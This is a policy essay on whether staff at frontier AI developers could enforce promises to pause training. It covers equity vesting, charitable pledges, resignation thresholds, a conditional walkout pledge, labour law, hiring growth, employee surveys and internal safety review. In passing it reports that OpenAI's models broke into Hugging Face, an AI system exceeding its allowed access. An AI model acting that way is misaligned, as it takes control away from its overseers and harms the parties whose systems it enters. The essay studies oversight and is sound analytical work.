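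Ordinary vesting penalises people for leaving, and OpenAI's agreement also penalised them for speaking afterwards. The employee in the example would forfeit $6 million of unvested shares by resigning, and under OpenAI's terms she would have put the other $4 million at risk by explaining why she resigned. Selling her shares beforehand would have protected her, but OpenAI controlled the tender offers, and Piper found that the company's documents let it exclude former employees from them.

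Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, refused to sign the agreement even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. His decision is evidence against the claim that people need to secure their money before they can object, though the agreement barred the colleagues who signed from telling anyone how much the money had influenced them.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents with similar powers. Within days of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise not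 to criticise was mutual.

These changes removed the most direct threat, but employees of an unlisted company still rely on it to arrange share sales. In the sale at the end of 2024, OpenAI still gave current employees priority over former ones. This disadvantaged everyone who had left, whatever they had said, including anyone who had resigned over safety. A listing should reduce this dependence. When the lock-ups at Anthropic end, a former employee who has criticised the company will be able to sell her vested shares on the stock exchange like any other investor.

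### Whether charitable pledges remove the incentive

Anthropic's staff have promised an unusual amount of their wealth to charity. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion in shares. If the $23 billion figure and the reported $232 billion in total holdings are both right, staff have pledged about a tenth of their holdings. For most of them, then, pledges cannot have removed much of the personal incentive.

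The co-founders have gone further by pledging 80% of their equity, or $112 billion at the listing price, which would leave them about $28 billion between them. If a pause cut the share price by 30%, they would lose $8.4 billion themselves and the recipients of their gifts would get $33.6 billion less. But the prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled when they will give, how much or to whom. If the price fell, a founder could still decide to keep all of their shares.

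If an employee is certain to honour her pledge of shares, a fall in their price still causes a loss, but the charity bears it. If the charity buys malaria nets, she may feel that loss more keenly than if the money were hers, because a lower price means fewer nets. The company's matching raises the amount at stake. If the employee in the example qualified for three matching shares for each share she pledged, her $8 million would become $32 million for charity, and a 30% fall would cost the recipients $9.6 million. Her personal loss would still be $0.6 million.

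Anthropic has also given its charitable Public Benefit Fund shares equal to 5% of the business, and Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Canelakes reports that the baseline is the listing price, so the board could next add shares at about $124.50 a share, 42% above the price on 23 November. A pause that held the price down would delay this, and employees who care about the fund's work could see that as a reason to continue development.

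People can give up personal profit and still have this charitable incentive. Pollard reports that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally. The nonprofit will still have more to spend if the shares rise. It could remove most of the incentive by selling soon and holding other investments. Employees' charities cannot do this with most of their shares until the lock-up ends.

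The cause a donor supports also affects her incentive to oppose a pause. Some of the organisations that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff work on AI safety. An employee who pledged her shares to reduce the danger from AI might decide that a pause would do more to reduce it than the donations lost. She would then have less reason to oppose a pause than a colleague who had pledged the same number of shares to fight poverty.

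## Whether threats to resign are credible

An employee who resigns over a broken pause promise may forfeit millions of dollars in unvested shares, so executives may doubt that many staff would do it. A threat to resign works only if staff are prepared to leave should the company refuse, and if the company would lose more from their departure than from giving in. Executives must also believe both of these things, because they decide before anyone has left.

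Suppose a company with 100 key researchers refuses to halt a training run it had promised to halt. Halting would set it back six months, and losing all 100 researchers would set it back nine. If the researchers could only stay or leave as a group, an executive who cared only about lost time would halt the run once she put the chance of a walkout above two-thirds, because two-thirds of nine months is six. If the threat came from a single researcher whose departure would set the company back two weeks, the executive would refuse to halt even if she were certain the researcher meant it.

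### Why everyone may wait for everyone else

But each researcher decides for herself. Suppose each of the 100 would leave only if at least 40 others did, because with fewer departures she expects the run to continue and her sacrifice to achieve nothing. Then everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, since in either case no researcher would want to change her decision after seeing what her colleagues had done.

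Any number of resignations between these two outcomes tends to move towards one of them. If ten people resign in anger, each has only nine companions and would rather be back at work. If 41 resign, each has 40 companions and is content to have left, while the remaining 59 see 41 departures and follow. The same researchers, with the same opinions about the danger, could therefore produce either no resignations or 100. An executive could not predict which by surveying them on how worried they were.

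If each of 100 researchers would resign only when at least 40 others did, a committed minority could trigger a mass resignation. Once 40 of them had decided to leave whatever happened, the other 60 would have enough company to leave too. Management could prevent resignations by persuading 60 researchers to stay whatever happened, because each of the remaining 40 could then expect at most 39 others to leave. Large enough retention payments could achieve this without changing anyone's mind about the danger.

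In practice, employees differ in how many colleagues must commit to resigning before they will, and they can only guess at one another's thresholds. A growing list of signatures helps, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft's offer of jobs also removed much of what employees stood to lose by leaving. But someone still has to recruit the first few dozen. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes several months spent asking people known for their concern about AI ethics and safety to act, nearly all of whom declined. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning.

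### Why a threat to keep building is easier to believe

A threat to resign is most credible when the employee would still want to leave after it had failed. A researcher who threatens to leave because her company has paused can get what she wants by joining a rival and continuing to train models there. But resigning wouldn't get a researcher the pause she wants, because her employer would replace her and continue the run, and the rival most eager to recruit her would want her to do the same work. Her managers can see this too, so they have less reason to believe her threat.

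Threats to resign over a pause also differ from an ordinary strike. A strike for higher pay ends when the employer raises pay, but a capability researcher who will return only when safety research has caught up is asking her employer to suspend her own job, perhaps for years.

Supporters of a pause have one advantage if they can act in large numbers, because a walkout would slow the company down even if it refused their demand. In the example, losing all 100 researchers would delay the company by nine months, which is longer than the halt they had asked for. But if its closest rival were only two months behind, the most advanced AI would be delayed by at most two months, and by less if some of the 100 joined the rival.

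Where supporters of a pause go next therefore matters a great deal. If a capability researcher leaves to work on safety in government or at a non-profit, she takes her labour away from the race and may do something useful with it. This gives her a reason to leave even if she expects her threat to fail, which makes the threat more believable. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of leading AI companies, mentions people who took this route by moving into independent auditing of AI, for example at AVERI. Safety work at another frontier developer is a less clear case, because the researcher may make that company's models safer but also helps it compete.

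These employers would struggle to hire 100 people at once, and they can't match a frontier developer's pay. Losing its safety researchers may also not do much to deter a company determined to keep developing, since it can postpone their work more easily than a training run. If many safety staff left at once, the company could even find it easier to continue.

Staff can lose less by refusing the work and staying than by resigning. In a September 2026 online discussion, *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities*, participants considered whether researchers should stop doing work they think harmful and wait to be fired. One participant expected companies to sideline such people instead, since a less useful employee is less trouble than a "safety martyr". A sidelined researcher would keep her salary and probably her visa, so she might be willing to act with fewer colleagues beside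 her. In the example, 16 people could start the cascade if the threshold fell from 40 to 15.

Staff at Google DeepMind in Britain, who voted to unionise in spring 2026, mainly over military contracts, have considered something similar. According to Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, they discussed "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly but keep making minor updates so that managers would not notice. This secrecy would protect participants but weaken the strike as a threat, because managers who can't tell how many people are on strike can assume that the number is small.

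Lovely thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he doubts that such tactics could stop those employers from building ever more capable AI. This relates to the second condition, since pressure that can end one contract, as at Google in 2018, may be too weak to win a halt.

Executives who want to pause can weaken employees' threats to quit if the company does so. Another discussion, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argued that a conditional pause is unlikely to go well unless the company has planned what its staff will do in the meantime, and that companies should consider buying back employees' shares. A capability researcher who has an interesting project and cash from a buyback has less reason to join a rival during a pause.

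### The market for researchers in 2025 and 2026

Competition for researchers has made it much easier to leave one developer for another. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but Meta soon hired enough OpenAI staff that OpenAI reviewed its pay. In May 2026 Lovely wrote of researchers who could command billion-dollar pay packages.

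Offers from rival companies help opponents of a pause most. A researcher with $6 million in unvested shares would gain by leaving for a rival that offered her $20 million, so her employer has to take her threat to leave seriously. If she wants to leave for a non-profit that pays $200,000 a year, the rival's offer doesn't reduce her loss, and it makes her sacrifice look larger because she is also turning down the $20 million.

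A company can sometimes respond to a safety complaint as it would to an outside job offer, by offering more money. In 2017 the founders of DeepMind tried to break away from Google, which had bought the company three years earlier, because they were increasingly worried about what Google would do with their inventions. Google raised the salaries and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed. The New York Times reported the episode, which Lovely retells as an example of an abandoned promise. The founders may have had other reasons for staying, such as access to Google's computers. Still, if a company can keep people this way, the raises would probably cost it far less than a long halt.

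Retention figures give a rough idea of how many departures companies already absorb. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. At OpenAI's rate, about 33 of every 100 recruits would leave within two years. Managers can plan for that because the departures are spread out and newcomers can learn from the people who remain. If 41 of them left in the same week, the company would lose as many people as it normally does in two and a half years, including many who could have trained replacements.

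High retention doesn't show whether people stay because they trust the company or because their shares are rising. The difference matters to executives because staff who stay because they trust the company might leave together if it broke a promise to pause, while staff who stay for the shares would probably remain.

By 2026 the job market was also getting worse for junior staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as it used more AI agents. A recent graduate who resigns may find it harder to return to the industry than a well-known researcher, who can expect several offers. The graduate's employer may also find it easier to do without her.

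Visas make resigning riskier for many other employees. According to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for a joint walkout, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad. Some have since become citizens or permanent residents, but those on visas such as the H-1B, which ties a skilled worker to a sponsoring employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs. A rival developer could probably sponsor them in time. A small charity might not have a suitable job or the money for lawyers, so the 60-day rule tends to push people who leave over safety back towards frontier developers.

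*What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that non-profits could offer jobs to researchers who resign over broken safety commitments. It argues that the annual cap on H-1B visas would not prevent this. The exemption from the cap covers universities and non-profit research organisations, not every charity, though people who already hold the visa can usually change employers without counting towards the cap again. The larger difficulty is that the jobs must be real, so a non-profit would need useful work for dozens of expensive researchers on short notice, and would have to commit to hiring them without knowing whether they would ever come.

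### What happened after individual resignations

Five researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly since 2024 for reasons relevant to this question. None of them publicly offered to stay if the company changed course, so their resignations were more protests than threats. The resignations show that some people will leave, but are only indirect evidence of what a company would do to keep them. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that resigning also removes all of a person's bargaining power with the employer.

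Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. He had joined hoping that the company would behave more responsibly as it came closer to building AI that matched human abilities. He told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*. After the press reported on the agreement he had refused to sign, OpenAI stopped threatening to take away the vested shares of people who left. This was a real concession to former staff, but it did not slow the company's research.

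Jan Leike resigned the following month, complaining that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its safety research. OpenAI responded with public reassurances, and before the end of May its board set up a safety and security committee that included Altman. The same announcement said that the company had begun training its next frontier model. Fortune listed eight more people who had left by late August, including a co-founder, John Schulman, but OpenAI had still not paused.

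Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, his two-page letter described "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and he planned to study poetry. His complaints were too broad to give Anthropic an obvious decision to reverse. Neither Tech Brew nor Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported a reply from Anthropic. The same month, the company weakened its commitment to pause training, a change it had probably been preparing for some time.

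Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times two days after Sharma's. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT because users had confided freely in it and the company would have "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers. She argued that such promises would not last, so repeating them could not have satisfied her, and Tech Brew reported no change of plan. Although her resignation was unrelated to a pause, she was opposing a new source of revenue, which a company is about as reluctant to give up as a new model.

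Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 attracted far more attention. According to Huxiu, he was a capability researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. In his statement, reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), he argued that no private company should begin building self-improving AI on its own authority. He thought agreements between American companies had become more realistic, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He also urged researchers elsewhere to "call for different conditions".

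Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately commented, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Nolan reported that, on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

One policy change came soon afterwards. By 16 September, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had agreed to Dario Amodei's proposal to place independent watchdogs inside AI companies, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon's post, which had more than 170 million views by then or shortly after, may have made the proposal harder to refuse. But executives were already under pressure from the Hugging Face break-in and the July statement, and hours before Coxon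 posted, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast. Watchdogs are also a much smaller concession than the temporary ban Coxon had in mind.

His colleagues' reactions are better evidence about the first condition for a threat. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and expected that many colleagues would too. He may well have meant it, but he could hold this view and still stay in his job, because one resignation is very unlikely to improve humanity's chances by a percentage point. To resign on these grounds, he would have to believe that enough others would leave with him, as in the example of the 100 researchers.

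### A pledge that binds only if others sign

The May 2026 proposal was meant to remove this obstacle. Each signer would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier developer signed the same promise. The proposer left both numbers open. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. The proposal listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the frontier developers.

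The proposer took some inspiration from biologists who agreed to stop work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. A survey would first ask employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, why. If there were enough interest, a website would then collect signers' real names and keep them secret until the pledge's condition was met. Until then, it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies.

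In the example of the 100 researchers, a pledge that took effect at 41 signatures would solve the problem of moving first. A researcher who signed would keep her job if only 20 others signed, and if 40 did, she would leave with them, as she wanted. The proposal also deals with the asymmetry between the two kinds of threat because it includes every leading developer, so no rival would be left to benefit from the walkout.

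Because the pledge requires enough signatures at every company, the least willing workforce can block it. With a threshold of 50 per company, the pledge would fail if 400 people signed at OpenAI and only 30 at DeepSeek. Fifty people are also a much larger share of a small laboratory than of Google DeepMind. The proposer recognised that researchers in China might face closer government scrutiny. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make the threshold much easier to reach, but employees who fear a Chinese lead would then have less reason to sign.

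Some signers might also break the pledge once it took effect. A researcher whose only fear was acting alone would have no reason to do so. But another might want the slowdown and still prefer to leave the walkout to her colleagues. If 60 people at her company had signed, she could keep working and the walkout would go on with 59. The website would publish the names, so her colleagues could shame her, but nobody could make her walk out. She could also withdraw before the pledge took effect, since the proposer wanted signers to be able to revoke it if their circumstances changed.

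The walkout's limited length makes defection less tempting, because three months without pay is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and people could return to their unvested shares if the company took them back. But executives would know when the walkout was due to end and could wait. AI agents might also keep some of the work going. According to Wilmers and colleagues, by August 2026 agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long stop would need xAI's staff to join.

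The pledge has a larger weakness as a way to enforce pause promises. It takes effect when enough people sign, whatever their companies have done, so executives could not prevent the walkout by keeping their promises. The LessWrong post on unionising describes nearly the opposite, with employees publicly agreeing to resign if their company crossed stated red lines. Executives could prevent that walkout by staying within the lines, but they could also look for ways to continue development without technically crossing them. A breach would have to be serious enough for employees to give up their shares, but come early enough for their resignations to help. Combining the two ideas would give employees a threat that executives could avoid by respecting a red line, with a minimum number of signers so that nobody had to act alone.

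Verifying signers is difficult under either plan. An organiser has to confirm that each signer works at a frontier developer without alerting the employer, and the proposer saw no way to verify a work email address without some risk. False signatures could trigger a walkout that was too small, while a leak could expose the signers before the walkout began. A trusted third party might hold the names. The LessWrong post also mentions Callisto, an encrypted system for reporting sexual assault in which a lawyer sees the reports only after enough people have named the same person. A pledge could use similar encryption, but someone would still have to confirm that the signers were employees and, later, that they had stopped work.

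Retaliation is a serious risk because US labour law gives this kind of walkout limited protection. Unions can require employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over business strategy. Supervisors have no right to union protection. Since the Supreme Court's 1938 decision in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio*, employers have been able to permanently replace people who strike over economic demands, though the strikers have priority when jobs open up. People who walk out over the pace of research may have even less protection if a court decides their protest was about the company's product and not their own working conditions.

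Commenters on the post pointed out that leading a team does not automatically make someone a supervisor, and that a union contract can protect members from unfair dismissal, help with visas and let shares keep vesting during a strike. Matt Bruenig, a lawyer who writes about labour law, disagreed with much of the post's pessimism and persuaded its writer that a union might be possible. But staff would need the contract in place beforehand, and winning one could take longer than a single training run.

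Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle for employees than for their companies. US antitrust law largely exempts workers who act together over their own labour, but an agreement between rival developers to stop training could be illegal. The exemption is weaker if employers take part, so executives who privately wanted a joint slowdown and encouraged their staff to sign the pledge might expose it to a claim that it was really an agreement between competitors.

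No group of employees appears to have adopted the pledge by early December 2026. The proposer could not lead the effort and offered it to anyone willing to take it up. Even the survey would need care, probably including a university or similar partner to review its ethics, because an employee could lose her job over her answers. It would still be the easiest way to learn how many researchers would stop work and how many colleagues they would need to join them. No open letter has yet included these questions.

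## How hiring and growth change what staff want

Any survey of how many researchers would stop work would soon go out of date, because most employees of the leading developers joined within the past three years. The newcomers missed the early arguments about safety, and many applied to companies that were already rich and famous.

### How fast the companies have grown

Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 by late that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI grew from 375 in February 2023 to 770 at the time of the November revolt. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tetley (2026).

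Google DeepMind's staff is harder to count, but two estimates show that it has roughly doubled since 2023. Woo (2025), in *Google DeepMind*, put it at 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* gives a lower estimate of 4,013 in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. FutureSearch explains that the estimates differ partly because other Alphabet companies formally employ DeepMind's people, so its British accounts give their cost but not their number.

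| Company | 2023 | Later count | Joined in between, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 300 (late in the year) | 5,300 (September 2026) | 94% |
| OpenAI | 770 (November) | 4,500 (March 2026) | 83% |
| OpenAI, if it meets its plan | 770 (November) | 8,000 (December 2026) | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 2,500 (September) | 5,600 (September 2025) | 55% |

The last column is calculated as if nobody had left, so the true shares are higher. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when it had at most about 300 employees. If it has kept 80% of them, they make up less than 5% of its current staff. OpenAI published its own that December, after the revolt, and in it first promised to halt under certain conditions. At least four-fifths of its staff in March 2026 had joined since then.

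The share is smaller at DeepMind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that sixteen companies, including Google, agreed in May 2024 to publish frameworks. If DeepMind grew at a steady rate, it had about 3,300 people then, and at least two-fifths of its staff in September 2025 had arrived since. Google moved some of them there with their existing teams, such as the one behind the Gemini app, so they did not choose DeepMind.

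Someone who joined a company after it made a promise may still care about that promise, and may even have taken the job because of it. But people who joined Anthropic after February 2026 chose a company that had already dropped its commitment to pause training, so they have less reason to feel betrayed if it keeps training.

How the mix of jobs has changed is less clear. OpenAI planned to put most of its new hires into product development, engineering, research and sales, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. Those areas cover most of what the company does, so the plan doesn't show whether researchers are becoming a smaller share of the workforce.

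### Attraction, selection and attrition

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes from the people in it, who grow more alike over time. People apply to organisations whose goals appeal to them (attraction), managers pick the applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). The goals originally come from the founder. Schneider warned that an organisation full of similar people may not notice when it needs to change.

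In 1998 he and three colleagues tested the idea on about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. This supports the general mechanism, but similar personalities don't necessarily imply similar opinions about training runs.

Staff turnover has probably removed likely supporters of a pause from OpenAI. After the safety departures of 2024, researchers worried about safety had good reason to apply elsewhere, and some of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic. Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon, both formerly of OpenAI, appear as Anthropic employees on a copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement.

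Moves like these concentrate worried researchers at one company without changing how many there are. Anthropic's executives then have more reason to fear a walkout over safety, and OpenAI's have less. If the worried researchers all end up at the company that was already the most careful, they will have the least influence at the companies most likely to break a promise to pause.

A reputation for safety also attracts people who think, as Joe Carlsmith did, that AI may destroy humanity but that Anthropic should help build it anyway. People who share those fears but think the company should stop have much less reason to apply, and interviewers have little reason to hire them. Anthropic could therefore fill up with employees who take the danger very seriously and still oppose a pause by the company.

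Money may now attract more applicants than safety does. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was worried about money coming before its mission. Some candidates were paying for interview coaching, and Aline Lerner, founder of the coaching company Interviewing.io, thought it made sense to spend a few thousand dollars on a chance of earning $200,000 more. Coaching could also help candidates sound committed to the mission, which would make it harder for interviewers to tell who is sincere. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that employees who joined for the mission might lose morale or leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values.

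Suppose a company has 300 employees, of whom 180 would resign if it broke a promise to pause. It then hires 5,000 more, of whom a fifth would do the same. The share who would resign falls from 60% to 22%, but their number rises from 180 to 1,180. Whether executives have more to fear from these resignations depends on the employees' roles. The company could probably carry on if most of the 1,180 work in sales, but if they include most of the people who can run its largest training jobs, losing them might do more harm than losing the original 180 would have.

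Growth also brings in people with a smaller financial cushion. After a 30% fall in the share price, someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 would still be far richer than she had expected to be. For a recruit who joined in autumn 2026, with shares granted at close to the listing price, the same fall would leave her pay worth much less than the company had promised. She might resent a pause more, but having spent less time at the company, she might also find it easier to leave, as Coxon did.

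Some people leave for reasons unrelated to AI risk. In August, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported new data on DeepMind's losses in the competition for researchers. The same month, as staff learned that Demis Hassabis was leaving as chief executive, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described an exhausted organisation. If tired people leave regardless of their views on the danger, attrition does not change the balance of opinion among those who stay. On Schneider's account, losing a founder may matter more. Stephanie Chan, a DeepMind researcher, had cited Hassabis in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* as a leader who publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

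### What surveys and interviews can tell us

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of a frontier developer's staff. The closest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be better for humanity.

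Many of the survey's respondents were academics, with no shares that a pause could devalue and no employer that had promised to pause. Company staff might be more worried, because they see new models first, or less worried, because people who find the work alarming avoid it. The survey also took place in 2023, before most of today's staff had joined and before AI wrote most of the leading companies' code.

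Interviews are more recent, but they reach only people willing to talk. Some of the researchers Axios interviewed in November 2026 wanted companies to halt all new training. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the July statement's signers and concluded that "they don't want a pause". Both accounts could be right, since neither gives the share of staff who hold each view.

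The Decoder observed that the signatories disagree among themselves. Among those from OpenAI, Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight any permanent pause, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Another, Geoff Penington, used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder to find.

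### Signatures as a rough measure

Open letters at least let us count signatories across a whole company. Andrew Trask, who runs the non-profit OpenMined, estimated the share of staff who had signed at three companies on the evening of 28 July 2026, the day the statement appeared. He divided each company's number of signatories by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Share using LinkedIn's headcount | Share using other headcounts |
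|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 10.3% (of 5,300) |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 4.4% (of 8,000) to 7.8% (of 4,500) |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 3.6% (of 5,600) |

LinkedIn's figure of 10,473 for OpenAI is probably too high, since the company planned to have only about 8,000 people by December. Google's 3.6% is probably too high a rate for DeepMind, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. All the rates rose a little over the next few days as more people signed.

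Anthropic leads on every headcount, as we would expect if worried people seek it out, but its lead over OpenAI could be threefold or quite small. Its chief executive and several co-founders also signed, which may have encouraged staff to do the same. Senior people signed at higher rates than others, perhaps because they are more worried, as Samuel Marks believes, or because the organisers concentrated on them, as Mowshowitz thought.

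In November 2023, 97% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. That is about 30 times the rate for the July 2026 statement, based on LinkedIn's headcount. The gap is not a reliable measure of how much more staff care about who runs the company than about the speed of AI, because the 2023 letter was much more urgent. Staff were trying to save their employer, and often their own money, within days. An employee could agree with all of the 2026 statement and still not bother to sign it.

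The risks differed too. In 2023 signers threatened to resign, but they had been promised jobs at Microsoft, and by the end anyone who hadn't signed stood out. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so signing was unlikely to anger an employer, and nobody would notice a missing name among thousands. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests some still saw a risk in signing publicly.

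The pool of people eligible to sign had also changed. The 770 employees of 2023 were going through the same crisis and could reach one another over a weekend. Three years later the workforce was several times larger, and many employees may not have heard about the statement on its first day. The 350 who had signed by that evening would have been almost half the company in 2023.

Comparing letters at the same companies gives a better idea of how much a letter's demand affects the number of employees who sign. In October 2025, a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that six current Anthropic employees had signed it, along with five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. None were in company leadership. Nine months later, about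 90 times as many Anthropic employees signed the July statement. Anthropic had grown, and OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, but the July statement also asked for far less and had the employers' approval.

In February 2026, workers signed a letter about military uses of AI. More than 40 people at OpenAI, about 1% of the company, had signed by the evening before Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wanted their own employer to accept limits, as supporters of a pause would. Few signatures on such a demand may mean that staff reject it or that they are afraid to sign, and a list of names can't show which.

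### What a good survey would ask

In a better survey, an outside organisation would question a random sample of each company's staff, including people in sales and operations. It would record each person's role, seniority, joining date and the rough value of any shares they still hold. It would also publish how many people refused to answer, since those who reply may care more than those who don't.

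The most important question would be whether respondents would support a halt by their own employer alone. The researchers might ask, "Suppose our newest model failed a safety test, and we had promised to stop if that happened. Would you support halting our largest training run for six months while our closest rival kept training?" They could vary the details at random, so that some people read about a one-month halt, some about a halt by every American company and some about one that included China. If 70% supported a halt by everyone and 25% supported a halt by one company, most of the support would depend on what rivals did.

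Anthropic's employees might well split this way if they believe the company will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, a view Mowshowitz finds in its prospectus. The survey should also ask whether respondents know what their employer has promised, because employees can't help enforce promises they don't know about.

Some people will hide their views even from an outsider. A list experiment, a common method for sensitive topics, can estimate how many people hold a view without anyone having to admit to it individually. Half the sample sees four harmless statements, such as "I often work at weekends", and each person reports only how many are true of them. The other half sees the same four plus "I would refuse to work on a training run that broke our safety framework". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30% would refuse.

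Repeating the survey every year would test Schneider's account directly. Suppose support for a pause by the company alone fell from 50% to 30% over two years. If support stayed at 50% among people who answered both times, the fall would have come from people joining and leaving, and managers could influence it through hiring. If support also fell to 30% among those people, some of them would have changed their minds while working there.

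## What safety researchers can stop from inside

Safety researchers are a minority at every frontier developer, but they don't need to persuade most of their colleagues if the company can't proceed with a model without their work. How much they can stop depends on whether the company's rules let them decide anything or only advise.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research in sealed-off computer environments, use by the company's staff, and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff test whether the model behaves as intended and how easily they can monitor it before it moves to internal use, where it gains access to the internet, the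 company's Slack messages and its source code.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities before a model is released and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or needs deeper study, for example by outside experts. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

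None of this gives safety staff a veto. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. They can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". They appoint its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted that the framework did not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot easily tell how independent they are.

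At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on their published rules and found that only Anthropic described such a risk officer in detail. Most left it unclear who could veto a decision.

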